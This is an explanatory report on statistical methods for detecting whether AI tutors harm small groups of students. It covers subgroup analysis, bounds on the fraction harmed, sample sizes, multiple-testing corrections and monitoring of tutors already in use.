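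Splitting the data leaves fewer students for each step. According to *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), machine learning algorithms can miss real differences in treatment effects when there are many characteristics and few people. Evaluators can recover some precision by rotating which part of the data they test on, using a procedure described in another guide from grf-labs.

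A trial of financial education in Brazil shows that results can depend on how students are ranked. The grf-labs guide analyses data on about 17,000 students at 850 high schools. The programme raised scores by 0.3 SD on average, and a causal forest predicted effects that varied somewhat between students. The rank-weighted test found no evidence that the forest's ranking was useful (p = 0.65). But when students were ranked by a single survey measure of how independently they handled money, the fifth with the lowest scores on that measure gained about 1.1 points more than the average gain of 4.35.

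That second result is weaker than it looks because the forest had already picked out this measure in the same data. Still, a simple ranking with a good reason behind it can be more useful than one built from 13 characteristics. A failed rank-weighted test doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally. The same caution applies to the finding that few effects varied on CK-12's science platform, although the amount of data there makes it more persuasive.

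### Shrinking noisy estimates

Estimates for small groups jump around, so statisticians often pull them towards the overall average. A common formula is

shrunken estimate = m + B(e − m), where B = v / (v + s²)

Here m is the average effect, e is the group's own estimate, s is the standard error of that estimate, and v is the variance of the true effects between groups. When the estimate is less precise, B is smaller and the result moves closer to the average.

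Shrinkage reduces the typical error across many groups and prevents many false alarms, including those that come from picking out the worst group. But it can also hide real harm to a small group. Suppose the average effect is +0.14 SD and true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that a large group and a small group each have an estimated effect of −0.10 SD.

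| Group | Standard error | B | Estimate before shrinkage | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.03 | 0.92 | −0.10 SD | −0.08 SD |
| Small | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.10 SD | +0.07 SD |

A report that gave only the last column would list the small group among those that gained. But if the true effects follow a bell curve, the same calculation gives about a 21% chance that the tutor harmed this group. Reporting both that probability and the original estimate would prevent the misunderstanding.

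The formula also assumes that the groups are interchangeable before the evaluator sees the data. That is reasonable for 50 similar schools, but less reasonable for English learners using a tutor that teaches through text, because there was already a reason to expect a different effect. Pulling their estimate towards the average for fluent readers reduces, by assumption, the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

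### Why a trial can't count the students harmed

None of these measures gives the fraction harmed, the share of students who would have done better without the tutor. If 60% of students pass a test without the tutor and 70% pass with it, the ten-point rise is the share who pass only with the tutor minus the share who pass only without it. Those shares could be 10% and 0%, or 40% and 30%, so the tutor could have caused no students to fail or 30% of them.

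| Type of student | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 60% | 30% |
| Passes only with the tutor | 10% | 40% |
| Passes only without the tutor | 0% | 30% |
| Fails either way | 30% | 0% |

The harmed share can't exceed 30%, because everyone in it fails with the tutor and only 30% of students do. In general, if p₀ is the pass rate without the tutor and p₁ the pass rate with it, the fraction harmed is between

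max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger trial would measure the two pass rates more precisely, but the range would stay at 0% to 30%. Kallus proves that a trial can determine the exact fraction only in extreme cases, such as when students with the same recorded characteristics all pass or all fail under one of the conditions.

Knowing more about the students can narrow the range. The evaluator calculates the limits separately for each type of student and then averages them:

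lower limit = average of max(0, p₀(x) − p₁(x))

upper limit = average of min(p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x))

The next table divides the same invented students in two different ways. The overall pass rates remain 60% and 70%.

| Group | Share of students | Pass without the tutor | Pass with the tutor | Possible fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prior scores | 50% | 90% | 96% | 0–4% |
| Low prior scores | 50% | 30% | 44% | 0–30% |
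| **All, divided by prior scores** | 100% | 60% | 70% | **0–17%** |
| English learners | 20% | 50% | 40% | 10–50% |
| Other students | 80% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 0–22.5% |
| **All, divided by language** | 100% | 60% | 70% | **2–28%** |

Dividing students by prior score lowers the upper limit on the share of students harmed to 17%, because almost all of the stronger students pass with the tutor, so few of them can be harmed. Dividing students by language raises the lower limit above zero. The pass rate among English learners falls from 50% to 40% with the tutor, so at least a tenth of them, or 2% of all students, would pass only without it. Some of the other 80% of students may also have been harmed, but their results don't prove it.

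Kallus found this pattern in a French trial of help for unemployed people. Moving everyone from privately run to publicly run counselling would have slightly raised the share who had a job within six months. Without information about the participants, the lower limit on the fraction harmed was zero. With that information, it was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change would have left some people worse off.

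A lower limit above zero needs careful testing, because chance will make some groups appear to have lost ground. If an evaluator divides students into 100 small groups and adds up every apparent loss, the total loss will be above zero even for a tutor that helps everyone. Kallus's method deals with this by estimating the effects in one part of the data and applying them to another.

The upper limit can overstate the harm a tutor does. If each student had a 50% chance of passing with or without the tutor, and the two outcomes were independent, the average effect would be zero but a quarter of students would pass only without the tutor. Kallus uses these numbers to show that an average of zero doesn't mean no harm. On a test, though, much of that quarter could reflect good and bad days rather than any effect of the tutor.

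Pass rates also leave out losses that don't cross the pass mark. A student who falls from 90 to 70 still passes. Even a precise range wouldn't show which students were harmed. Kallus suggests looking first at the types of student for whom the estimated effect is zero or negative.

### Grouping students by how they would use the tutor

Principal stratification groups students by how they would use a tutor if they had it. The earlier estimate of how delayed hints affect students who game the system used this method.

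Sales, Vanacore and Ottmar (2022), in *GEEPERs*, give the example of students who request hints. The effect on these students is their average score with the tutor minus the average score of control students who would have requested hints. The trial supplies the first number directly. To estimate the second, their method takes three steps:

1. Among students with the tutor, it models how the chance of requesting hints depends on characteristics recorded before the trial.
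2. It uses that model to give each control student a probability of being a hint user.
3. It fits a regression that estimates separate effects for hint users and other students.

This measure doesn't assume that students who ignore the tutor are unaffected, as the usual estimate of a tutor's effect on its users does. It could therefore detect a loss among students who sit idle while the tutor replaces their lessons. But it can't show that the behaviour causes the loss, because students who request hints, for example, may respond differently to the tutor for other reasons.

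Sales and Pane used principal stratification to test whether Cognitive Tutor worked less well for students it often moved on before they had mastered a section. They analysed data from 5,308 high-school students in the second year of the trial. If anything, the tutor seemed to work better for those students, the opposite of what we would expect if the average hid harm to them. But the evidence is weak. In a simple version of the model, the 95% interval for the difference between students with high and low mastery ran from −0.3 to +0.2 SD. That version also fitted badly, so they built a more complex one that accounted for how hard each section was.

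Estimates of the effect on non-users depend heavily on what the model includes. Sales, Vanacore and Ottmar tested their method on simulated trials with 500 students in each condition. When the method's assumptions held, its 95% intervals contained the true effect on non-users about 96% of the time. When the effect also varied with a background characteristic that the model left out, the intervals contained the true effect only about 40% of the time. This is a serious weakness here, because the reason to look beyond the average is that effects may vary with students' backgrounds.

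An older approach, which assumes scores within each group follow a bell curve, did slightly worse in the same test. When scores were spread evenly instead, its intervals contained the true effect less than half the time, even though the effect did not vary with background.

*Fully Latent Principal Stratification with Misspecified Measurement Models in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports more encouraging results from simulations based on Cognitive Tutor trial data. Pei, Sales and colleagues simulated students whose progress depended on two hidden traits, then fitted a model that assumed only one. The estimate of the average effect was still reliable, but in the hardest case, the 95% intervals for how the effect varied with the trait contained the true value only 82% of the time. An evaluator looking for harm needs that second estimate, so it makes sense to try several models and report whether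 the students who appear worse off change from one model to another.

### Why fair predictions don't show fair learning

Besides AUC, developers can use ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, to compare how well a tutor's model predicts answers from different groups. An ROC curve describes a model that predicts right and wrong answers. As the developer varies the threshold for predicting a right answer, the curve plots the share of right answers that the model identifies against the share of wrong answers that it mistakes for right ones. For two groups a and b,

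ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_a(t) − ROC_b(t)| dt

where t is the share of wrong answers mistaken for right ones. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) calls it a widely adopted fairness measure. It can find differences that a comparison of AUCs misses. If one group's curve is higher at some thresholds and lower at others, the areas under the two curves can be equal while the area between them is not.

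ABROCA can't be negative, so random differences between the curves push it up even when the model works equally well for both groups. Borchers and Baker (2024) found this in simulations in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. They advise particular care when right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse. In their audit of newer models, Dang and colleagues therefore shuffled the group labels 200 times and checked whether the real ABROCA was larger than the values from the shuffled labels.

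ABROCA compares how accurately a model predicts different groups' answers, so even a significant result doesn't show whether students learned. If a tutor lowered English learners' scores by 0.20 SD but its model predicted their answers exactly as well as everyone else's, ABROCA would be zero.

Like AUC, ABROCA misses an overestimate that is the same for everyone in a group. Dang and colleagues also compared error rates at a fixed threshold, which can detect such an overestimate. These checks are easy to run because they need no control group, and they can show where a tutor may be misjudging students. A developer still needs to compare the tutor with other teaching to find out whether those students learn less.

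### Choosing between the measures

A short list of named subgroups, with an interval for each effect, is the best starting point for most trials. When the outcome is pass or fail, bounds on the fraction of students harmed take little extra work, and reporting them makes it harder to claim that a positive average means no student was harmed. Causal forests and principal stratification are more useful for suggesting groups to examine in the next trial than for proving harm.

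| Measure | Data needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in each named subgroup | A trial and characteristics recorded beforehand | An average loss in a listed group | Unlisted groups, and losses that gains in the same group cancel out |
| Worst-group effect | The same, with a correction for picking the lowest estimate | The largest average loss among listed groups | The same losses; without the correction, it can mistake noise for harm |
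| Change in the gap | The same, for two groups | One group gaining more than another | A loss that both groups share, or one that narrows the gap |
| Effects across the score distribution | Scores from a trial | A fall at some level of achievement | Which students lost, and losses hidden by changes in rank |
| Causal forest with tests on separate data | A large trial and many characteristics | Losses in combinations of characteristics that nobody listed | Small groups and characteristics that nobody recorded |
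| Shrunken subgroup estimates | Estimates for several comparable groups | Losses large or precise enough to remain after shrinkage | Real losses in small groups |
| Bounds on the fraction harmed | A trial; characteristics narrow the range | The smallest and largest possible share of students who lost | Who lost, and often the approximate number |
| Principal stratification | A trial, usage records and characteristics that predict use | Losses among students who would use the tutor in a particular way | Losses that a wrong model hides |
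| ABROCA | A model's predictions and students' answers | Differences in how well the model ranks answers | Any effect on learning |

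## Which experiments can detect harm to a small group?

A measure can reveal harm only if the experiment includes enough of the students who are harmed. Most trials recruit only enough students to detect an average gain, and that number is usually far too small to detect a loss in a small group.

### How many students a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% test, that requires a true effect about 2.8 times as large as its standard error. If a trial randomly assigns half of its N students to the tutor, and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 2/√N. The number of students needed is therefore

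N = (2 × 2.8 / effect)²

Detecting an average gain of 0.15 SD takes about 1,400 students. Detecting a loss of 0.10 SD in one group takes about 3,100 students from that group, or about 31,000 in all if the group makes up 10% of students.

The trial of 1,400 students would include about 140 from the group. It would have roughly a 9% chance of detecting their loss of 0.10 SD, and the loss would have to be 0.47 SD for that chance to reach 80%.

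A good pretest reduces these numbers. If pretest scores explain half of the variation in final scores, adjusting for them removes half of the noise and halves the sample. Assigning whole classrooms has the opposite effect, because students in one class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. It multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of students per class who count towards the estimate and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classrooms. The table assumes classes of 25, a ρ of 0.15, and a pretest that explains half of the variation both within and between classrooms.

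| Design | Students to detect an average of +0.15 SD | Group members to detect −0.10 SD | All students, if the group is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual assignment | 1,400 | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| Individual assignment, pretest | 700 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Classroom assignment | 6,400 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| Classroom assignment, pretest | 3,200 | 1,900 | 19,000 |

Assigning whole classes instead of individual students multiplies the sample needed to detect an average effect by 4.6, but the sample needed for the small group by only about 1.2, because each class contains two or three of the group's members. If schools teach the group in separate classes, this advantage disappears, and an experiment without a pretest would need about 14,000 students from the group alone.

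In the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini, adjusting for starting scores cut the standard error from 0.137 to 0.115, about as much as adding 40% more classrooms would. It also raised the estimated effect from 0.216 to 0.258 SD, because the classrooms with the tutor had by chance started about 0.17 units behind the others. A pretest may help less with the students of most concern. If weak readers all score near the bottom, their pretest scores predict little about their final scores.

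Researchers often assign whole classrooms rather than individual students because the tutor changes the whole lesson, or because students would share it with classmates in the control group. Google & Fab AI point out that such sharing would narrow the difference between the two groups. This would make an estimate of benefit more conservative, but it would also make any harm look smaller. Sharing probably mattered little in Sierra Leone, where their monitors recorded only two incidents.

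### When there are too few classrooms

The usual standard error is unreliable when a trial has few classrooms, because it relies on those classrooms to estimate how much classrooms vary in general. Five pairs of classrooms give only five differences, and if these happen to be unusually alike, the standard error will be too small. With five pairs, researchers who call any effect larger than 1.96 standard errors significant will get a false positive about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

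The simplest remedy is a stricter cut-off from the t distribution, which allows for this extra uncertainty. The cut-off is 2.78 standard errors for five pairs and 2.14 for a plain comparison of 16 classrooms. The apparent grade 7 loss in Sierra Leone is 2.1 standard errors, just below the cut-off for 16 classrooms. Statistical packages also offer corrections for the formula's tendency to understate the error.

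Randomization inference avoids the formula. The researcher lists every way the lottery could have turned out, recalculates the effect for each, and counts how many are at least as large as the actual estimate. With five pairs there are 32 possible outcomes, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A five-pair trial therefore can't find significant harm at the 5% level with this test, however much harm the tutor did. A six-pair trial could, but only if every pair showed harm.

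How well an experiment can detect harm to a small group depends on how many classrooms contain members of that group, so testing more students in the same classrooms does little to help. A trial with 48 classrooms may have English learners in only eight of them.

### Comparing the effects on two groups

Researchers often test whether a tutor's effect differs between two groups, which statisticians call an interaction. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why this usually takes so many people. Suppose each group contains half of the N students. The effect in each group then has a standard error of 2/√(N/2), and subtracting one effect from the other combines both errors:

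standard error of the difference = 4/√N

When two groups are the same size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many students, so detecting a difference of 0.15 SD between the groups' effects requires about 5,600 students, compared with 1,400 for an average effect of 0.15 SD.

Differences between groups are often smaller than the average effect. Detecting a difference half the size of the average effect takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has about 10% power to detect that difference, and Gelman shows that the estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times too large. So if a small trial finds a striking difference between groups, the true difference is probably smaller.

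A difference between groups is easier to detect when the effect reverses in one group than when it only shrinks. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* therefore bases its sample sizes on the shape of the interaction, including whether the effect shrinks or reverses. Suppose a tutor raises most students' scores by 0.20 SD and lowers those of a 10% minority by 0.10 SD. A trial that assigns students individually needs about 3,900 of them to detect the 0.30 SD difference, which would show that the tutor works less well for the minority. It needs 31,000, about eight times as many, to show that the tutor lowers the minority's scores.

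### Designing the trial around the group

An evaluator who names the important groups in advance can concentrate on them. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug trials, only planned analyses count as confirmatory, and researchers should keep a formal record of when they finalized the plan. A plan for testing an AI tutor should name each group, the outcome, the expected direction of the effect and the smallest loss that would lead to action. Without such a plan, researchers can try many groups and report the one with the most interesting result.

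Stratifying means randomizing separately within each group, so that about half of the English learners get the tutor. When assigning classrooms, researchers can first pair those with similar pretest scores and numbers of English learners. Both methods prevent an uneven split, but neither increases the number of students in a small group.

Experiments that oversample the small group can detect harm with fewer students. If researchers recruit from schools where 40% of students are English learners, they need about 7,800 students instead of the 31,000 needed in a representative sample. They could also enrol 3,100 English learners and 1,400 other students, then weight the results to estimate the average for the whole population. But schools with many English learners may have more specialist teachers, so the tutor may do more harm in schools with few English learners.

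Pooling trials is another way to study more members of a small group. *Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments* (Prihar, Syed and colleagues, 2022) combined 50 experiments in ASSISTments. The 30,408 students took part 50,752 times, since some were in several experiments. Each experiment had about 1,000 students on average, so a 10% minority would have about 100 members in each, far too few to detect a loss of 0.10 SD. Across all 50, the minority would provide about 5,000 results, which would be enough if every experiment had tested the same change and measured the same outcome. The experiments tested different changes, so the real gain from pooling would be smaller.

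Researchers therefore have to agree on common measures before the trials begin. FDA guidance recommends agreeing on uniform definitions and outcomes while a series of trials is still being designed. Researchers also need to publish every result, because pooling only the successful trials would leave out much of the harm. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), the non-profit will publish a synopsis of every evaluation it commissioned in 2025–26, including the disappointing and inconclusive ones.

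Students should take the final test after a delay and without the tutor. AI Hub for Education found that AI tools improved performance while students had access to them, but had mixed effects when students worked alone. A test taken with the tool measures the student and the software together, so the students who rely on the software most may appear to benefit most. A delay also lets researchers see what students forget, although more students will have left by the time of the test.

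### False alarms

An evaluator who tests 20 groups at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average if the tutor has no effect on any of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. On average, half of these false alarms will look like harm, since chance produces apparent gains equally often. If the tutor helps every group, false signs of harm will be rarer.

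Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms by requiring smaller p-values. Suppose the five smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.030 and 0.045.

| Method | Rule | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Flag every p-value below 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value below 0.05/20 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 1 |
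| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flag the k smallest | 3 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Holm is always at least as likely to detect a real effect, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false alarms but limits them to 5% of flagged groups on average, at least when the tests are independent.

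All three make real harm harder to find. A trial with 80% power to detect a loss in one group has 41% power after a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups. Restoring 80% power would take about 6,000 members of the group instead of 3,100. Naming fewer groups reduces this loss of power. TGA's *multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, notes that a correction may be unnecessary when researchers choose the main outcome in advance and treat other outcomes as supporting evidence.

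A strict correction for multiple comparisons may be the wrong choice when screening for harm. The FDA says in its guidance that missing a real effect (a Type II error) is usually the bigger worry in drug safety. It allows researchers to use p-values to flag differences for further attention. It also warns against reading too much into unplanned subgroup results, but still asks researchers to assess and report apparent harm to a subgroup.

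The next table shows the trade-off for a group of 1,000 students who truly lose 0.10 SD. The last column shows how many false signs of harm to expect among 20 other groups of the same size that the tutor doesn't affect.

| Rule for flagging harm | Chance of flagging the real loss | False signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss significant at the 20% level, one-sided | 77% | 4 |
| Loss significant at the usual 5% level, two-sided | 35% | 0.5 |
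| The same, with Bonferroni for 20 groups | 7% | 0.025 |

The loose screen is worth using if a flag leads to a second trial, with a stricter test and new students from only the flagged groups. A flag alone would be a poor reason to withdraw the tutor immediately, because four of the flagged groups would lose a tutor that did them no harm and, in practice, might have been helping some of them.

### Experiments that favour the winner

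Adaptive experiments, such as those that use Thompson sampling, shift students towards the version that seems to work better, so fewer students receive the worse one. But this leaves little data on a minority that needs a different version from the majority.

Suppose version B is 0.22 SD better than version A for a minority of 1,000 students, while A is better for everyone else. The table shows how an experiment's ability to detect this depends on how many of the minority receive B.

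| Minority students on A and B | Standard error | Power to detect the 0.22 SD difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.063 | 94% |
| 800 and 200 | 0.079 | 79% |
| 950 and 50 | 0.145 | 33% |

With only 50 of the 1,000 students on B, the experiment provides as much information as one with 190 students split evenly. Most of those 50 will have used B early in the experiment, and they may differ from students who arrived later. Chance can also make a version look poor at the start, and the algorithm may stop using it before further results correct the mistake.

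An algorithm with data on who belongs to the minority could learn to give them B. Without that data, a minimum share of students for each version is a reasonable safeguard. In the second row, a minimum of 20% preserves most of the statistical power. But it also gives a fifth of students the version that looks worse, so developers should lower the minimum once the results for the named groups are clear.

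### Randomizing inside the software

Large samples are easier to get when the software assigns students to different versions. Zhang, Schuetze and Zengilowski (2025) describe E-TRIALS, a free tool for running randomized trials inside ASSISTments. It began in 2014 as the ASSISTments Testbed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. A researcher can write an alternative hint or explanation, and the software randomly assigns students to it as they do their ordinary work.

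According to E-TRIALS's *Deploy your RCT independently, with our Teachers for Research & Feedback Group*, researchers can also work with particular teachers or recruit their own participants, and these studies can last for months. All researchers must publicly register their plans before they can get the data. If a plan names the groups to be studied, registration makes it harder to pick out other groups after seeing the results.

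Carnegie Learning's UpGrade is an open-source counterpart that other companies can connect to their own products. It can assign whole groups as well as individuals to a version, so a class can stay on the same one. By April 2026, researchers had used it in more than 80 studies with hundreds of thousands of learners, according to Digital Promise's *New Grants Advance Math Education Research Through Integration of Carnegie Learning’s UpGrade* (2026). At that time Digital Promise, a non-profit, was funding two more companies, RightOn Education and Teachley, to connect UpGrade to their math software over six months.

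UpGrade can also run adaptive experiments. UpGrade's *EASI System Architecture* shows it connected to an engine for Thompson sampling and contextual bandits, with links to MATHia and Carnegie Mellon University's courseware. In these experiments, it would be especially useful to assign each version to at least a minimum share of the students in each named group.

Long-term funding is less certain. The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) awarded about $2 million to extend E-TRIALS (IES, *Revisions to the ASSISTments Digital Learning Platform*, 2021), a similar sum for work on MATHia and UpGrade (IES, *MATHia*, 2021), and $3 million for a network linking such platforms (IES, *The SEER Research Network for Digital Learning Platforms*, 2021). All three award periods ran to 31 August 2026. Digital Promise expected to announce more grant competitions later in the year.

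These platforms usually compare one version of the software with another. E-TRIALS, for example, received part of its grant to test new help against the best help found so far. Such experiments can show that a group learns less with one version than with another, but they can't show that the group would do better without the tutor unless some students or classrooms go without it. Researchers also need to know which students are English learners, and they can't tell that from answers to mathematics problems.

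### When students choose whether to get help

Students who ask for help are usually struggling, so comparing them directly with other students can make good tutoring look harmful. In *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this without a randomized trial. They studied human tutors whom students could call into a text chat on Eedi, and proposed using the same method for AI tutors.

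The researchers first trained a neural network on the records of 676 students who never asked for a tutor, then used it to estimate what other students knew just before each problem. Next, they used a causal forest to compare 5,163 problems on which students got tutoring with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by another 665 students who never asked for a tutor. The comparison adjusted for the network's estimates and each student's past accuracy.

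Tutoring raised the chance of answering the next problem correctly by an estimated 4.0 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 5.5), and the chance of a correct answer on the next skill by 2.7 points. Students with lower estimated knowledge benefited more. Disadvantaged students benefited about 0.2 points less than others.

The predicted effects of individual sessions ranged from −21 to +20 points, which Vanacore and colleagues take as a sign that some sessions were counterproductive. They may be right, but a causal forest's predictions can vary widely even when the true effects don't, and the most extreme of several thousand predictions are the most likely to contain large errors. The most negative predictions are a reason to read the transcripts of those sessions, but they don't prove that the sessions did harm.

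A placebo test, which estimates the effect of tutoring on a problem the student answered earlier, raises further doubt. The effect should be zero because tutoring can't change the past, but the estimate was −1.67 points, with an interval from −3.10 to −0.24. It became non-significant only after a Bonferroni correction, which helps limit false claims of benefit but here makes a flaw in the method easier to miss.

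Vanacore and colleagues reasonably conclude that any bias probably makes tutoring look less helpful than it is. But the bias may differ between groups. If disadvantaged pupils wait until they are more confused before asking for help, the method could underestimate their benefit more than other pupils', and the small gap between the two groups could be an artefact.

The researchers didn't randomize because denying help to a struggling student could be unethical and disruptive. Randomizing the type of help avoids much of that problem. The Eedi trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* did this, and students could cancel a chat and get a written hint instead, so nobody had to go without help.

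A cutoff design is another option when a school gives a tutor only to students below a certain score. Students just below the cutoff should be much like those just above it, so a sudden change in later results at that point suggests that the tutor had an effect. The design requires that nobody can manipulate their score to get a place and that no other programme starts at the same cutoff. A study of human tutors in the next section uses this design.

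Even under favourable assumptions (a cutoff in the middle of a bell curve and straight-line relationships), the design needs about 2.75 times as many students as a randomized trial. It also estimates the effect only for students near the cutoff. If a school offers a tutor to everyone below the 40th percentile, the result provides little evidence about students at the 5th, who may be the most likely to be harmed.

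### Students who miss the final test

Dropout can hide harm even in a large randomized trial. Suppose 1,000 students have the tutor and 1,000 don't, with 100 English learners in each group. All 100 English learners without the tutor take the final test and 60 pass. Of the 100 with the tutor, 20 become discouraged and leave. The other 80 take the test and 48 pass. Among those who take the test, the pass rate is 60% in both groups, so the tutor seems to make no difference.

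If the 20 who left would all have failed, the true pass rate with the tutor is 48%, a loss of 12 points. Yet few evaluators would worry about this dropout, because the 20 are only 2% of all students with the tutor. Trials should therefore report dropout separately for each named group, with and without the tutor.

In Sierra Leone, dropout was low and gives little sign of hidden harm. About 93% of students in the tutor classrooms took the final test, compared with 91% in the control classrooms. Lower-scoring students were somewhat more likely to miss the test in the control classrooms but not in the tutor classrooms, though this difference was not statistically significant. If anything, losing weaker students from the control group would make the tutor look slightly worse.

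When some students' results are missing, an evaluator can calculate the best and worst cases. If all 20 missing English learners had passed, the pass rate with the tutor would be 68%, an effect of +8 points. If none had passed, the effect would be −12 points. A school's own exam records can narrow that range, because they often include students who stopped using the tutor or missed the researchers' test.

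## How should a tutor already in use be monitored?

A trial before rollout shows how one version of a tutor affected the students who took part, but the tutor may have changed by the time a school reads the result. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, report that Khan Academy ran more than 40 live experiments on Khanmigo in five months, typically for a week or two each. In one, the developers replaced GPT-4o, the language model behind the practice exercises, with the newer GPT-4.1, and Khanmigo then gave away the final answer 97% less often.

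*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* calls a tutor that is updated while in use a "moving intervention". It adds that old evidence can still be useful after an update, since the model or interface can change while the kind of practice and feedback stays much the same. Developers should therefore keep a dated record of versions and mark the changes most likely to affect teaching, such as a new mastery rule.

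Students also change how they use a tutor. When an update made Khanmigo better at withholding answers, students soon found new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappeared. A district may extend a tutor to schools unlike those in the trial. If the tutor keeps learning from its own data, it may drift towards whatever suits the majority.

### Keeping a comparison group

Khanmigo's main quality measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the students who log on during holidays are more motivated. An update released in late November would have looked like a success even if it had no effect. Comparing students with and without the update over the same weeks would guard against this mistake.

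A holdout is a randomly chosen group of students who stay on ordinary teaching or on the previous version of the tutor. Only a holdout on ordinary teaching can show whether the tutor leaves students worse off than they would be without it, but a holdout on the previous version withholds less from students. A district could use an ordinary-teaching holdout in the tutor's early years and a previous-version holdout for each major update.

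Most of Khan Academy's experiments assign each conversation to a version of the tutor, so the same student may use both versions in one week. This produces data quickly, but it can't measure a version's effect on a student over a year. To measure that, the district has to assign each student or class to one version.

In a staggered rollout, every school eventually gets the tutor, in an order chosen by lottery. The schools still waiting serve as the comparison group. This design is often easier to explain to parents, but the comparison ends when the last schools start.

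Estonia has combined a national rollout with a randomized trial. According to Apolitical, a policy website, the University of Tartu is running the trial of the country's AI learning app with Stanford University and OpenAI. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that the programme reached 99% of upper secondary schools in its first year and is waiting for an impact study before it approaches primary schools. Waiting protects younger pupils while the evidence is thin, but primary pupils are too different from 16-year-olds to serve as a comparison group.

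### A district of 20,000 students

Suppose a district has 20,000 students, of whom 12%, or 2,400, are English learners. It randomly keeps 10% of all students on ordinary teaching for a year. The holdout then contains about 240 English learners, and the other 2,160 have the tutor. If a pretest explains half of the variation in final scores, the standard error of the tutor's effect on English learners is

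√(0.5 × (1/240 + 1/2,160)) = 0.048 SD

Under the earlier rule of 2.8 standard errors, the district has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.13 SD. The next table compares this design with others.

| Design | English learners without the tutor | Loss it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% holdout | 120 | 0.19 SD |
| 10% holdout | 240 | 0.13 SD |
| 20% holdout among English learners | 480 | 0.10 SD |
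| Half of 40 schools wait a year | 1,200 | 0.16 SD |
| 10% holdout in five such districts | 1,200 | 0.06 SD |

These figures assume that every student takes the final test, that nobody in the holdout uses the tutor, and that English learners' scores vary as much as other students'. They also assume that the district assigns students individually, except in the fourth row, which assumes that 5% of the variation in scores lies between schools. The smallest loss that a 10% holdout could reliably detect would rise from 0.13 to 0.15 SD if either the district assigned whole classes of 25, as in the earlier power calculations, or a fifth of the students missed the test.

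A single district would miss many losses that matter. If English learners lost 0.10 SD, as much as students gain in the median education trial, a 10% holdout would have a 55% chance of detecting the loss. For a group that made up 2% of students, the loss would have to reach 0.33 SD to have an 80% chance of being detected. Pooling data across districts is the best solution, but the districts have to use the same version of the tutor, the same tests and the same definition of an English learner.

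### Measures and groups

As in a trial, the main outcome measure should be a test students take without the tutor, such as a state exam or a short common test each term. Because these results arrive slowly, the district also needs early signals from the software, such as time spent, errors, use of hints and the share of students who quit before finishing.

Early signals can reveal some problems much sooner. Suppose half of the 2,160 English learners get an update and half stay on the old version. If the update raises the share who quit a session early from 10% to 14%, the district has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise after one session per student.

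But these signals are often ambiguous. Extra time may mean that students are stuck or that they are persisting. When Khan Academy shortened some of the background guidance it gave Khanmigo, the tutor gave away answers 86% less often, but students' active engagement fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think engagement fell because students used more of their messages to ask for the answer. Some signals rely on another language model to read the conversations. The one that checks Khanmigo's mathematics missed 41% of the errors human experts found. If such a checker missed more errors in conversations with English learners, the tutor would appear to work better for them than it does.

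The list of groups to monitor should be short, because each one adds false alarms. Five would be reasonable for most districts: English learners, students with disabilities, students from poor families, the quarter of students with the lowest prior scores, and the quarter with the highest.

### Checking results more than once

A district that compares groups every term and acts on the first significant result will get too many false alarms. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found in simulations that checking the data twice raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to above 8%, and checking four times raised it to above 11%.

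Sequential tests solve this by setting stricter thresholds for each look. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* explains that researchers divide the permitted 5% error rate among the looks they plan. A common plan, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, allots very little of it to early looks, when results are least stable. This plan needs few extra participants. In the same simulations, adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 people per group to at most 519.

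*To continue or not to continue*, a trial of whether patients can stop antipsychotic medication after a first episode of psychosis, uses thresholds of this kind for two interim analyses and a final one. The table applies them to English learners in the district, assuming a standard error of 0.048 SD at each analysis.

| Look | p-value must be below | Estimated loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| End of first term | 0.0021 | 0.15 SD |
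| End of second term | 0.0105 | 0.12 SD |
| End of year | 0.025 | 0.11 SD |

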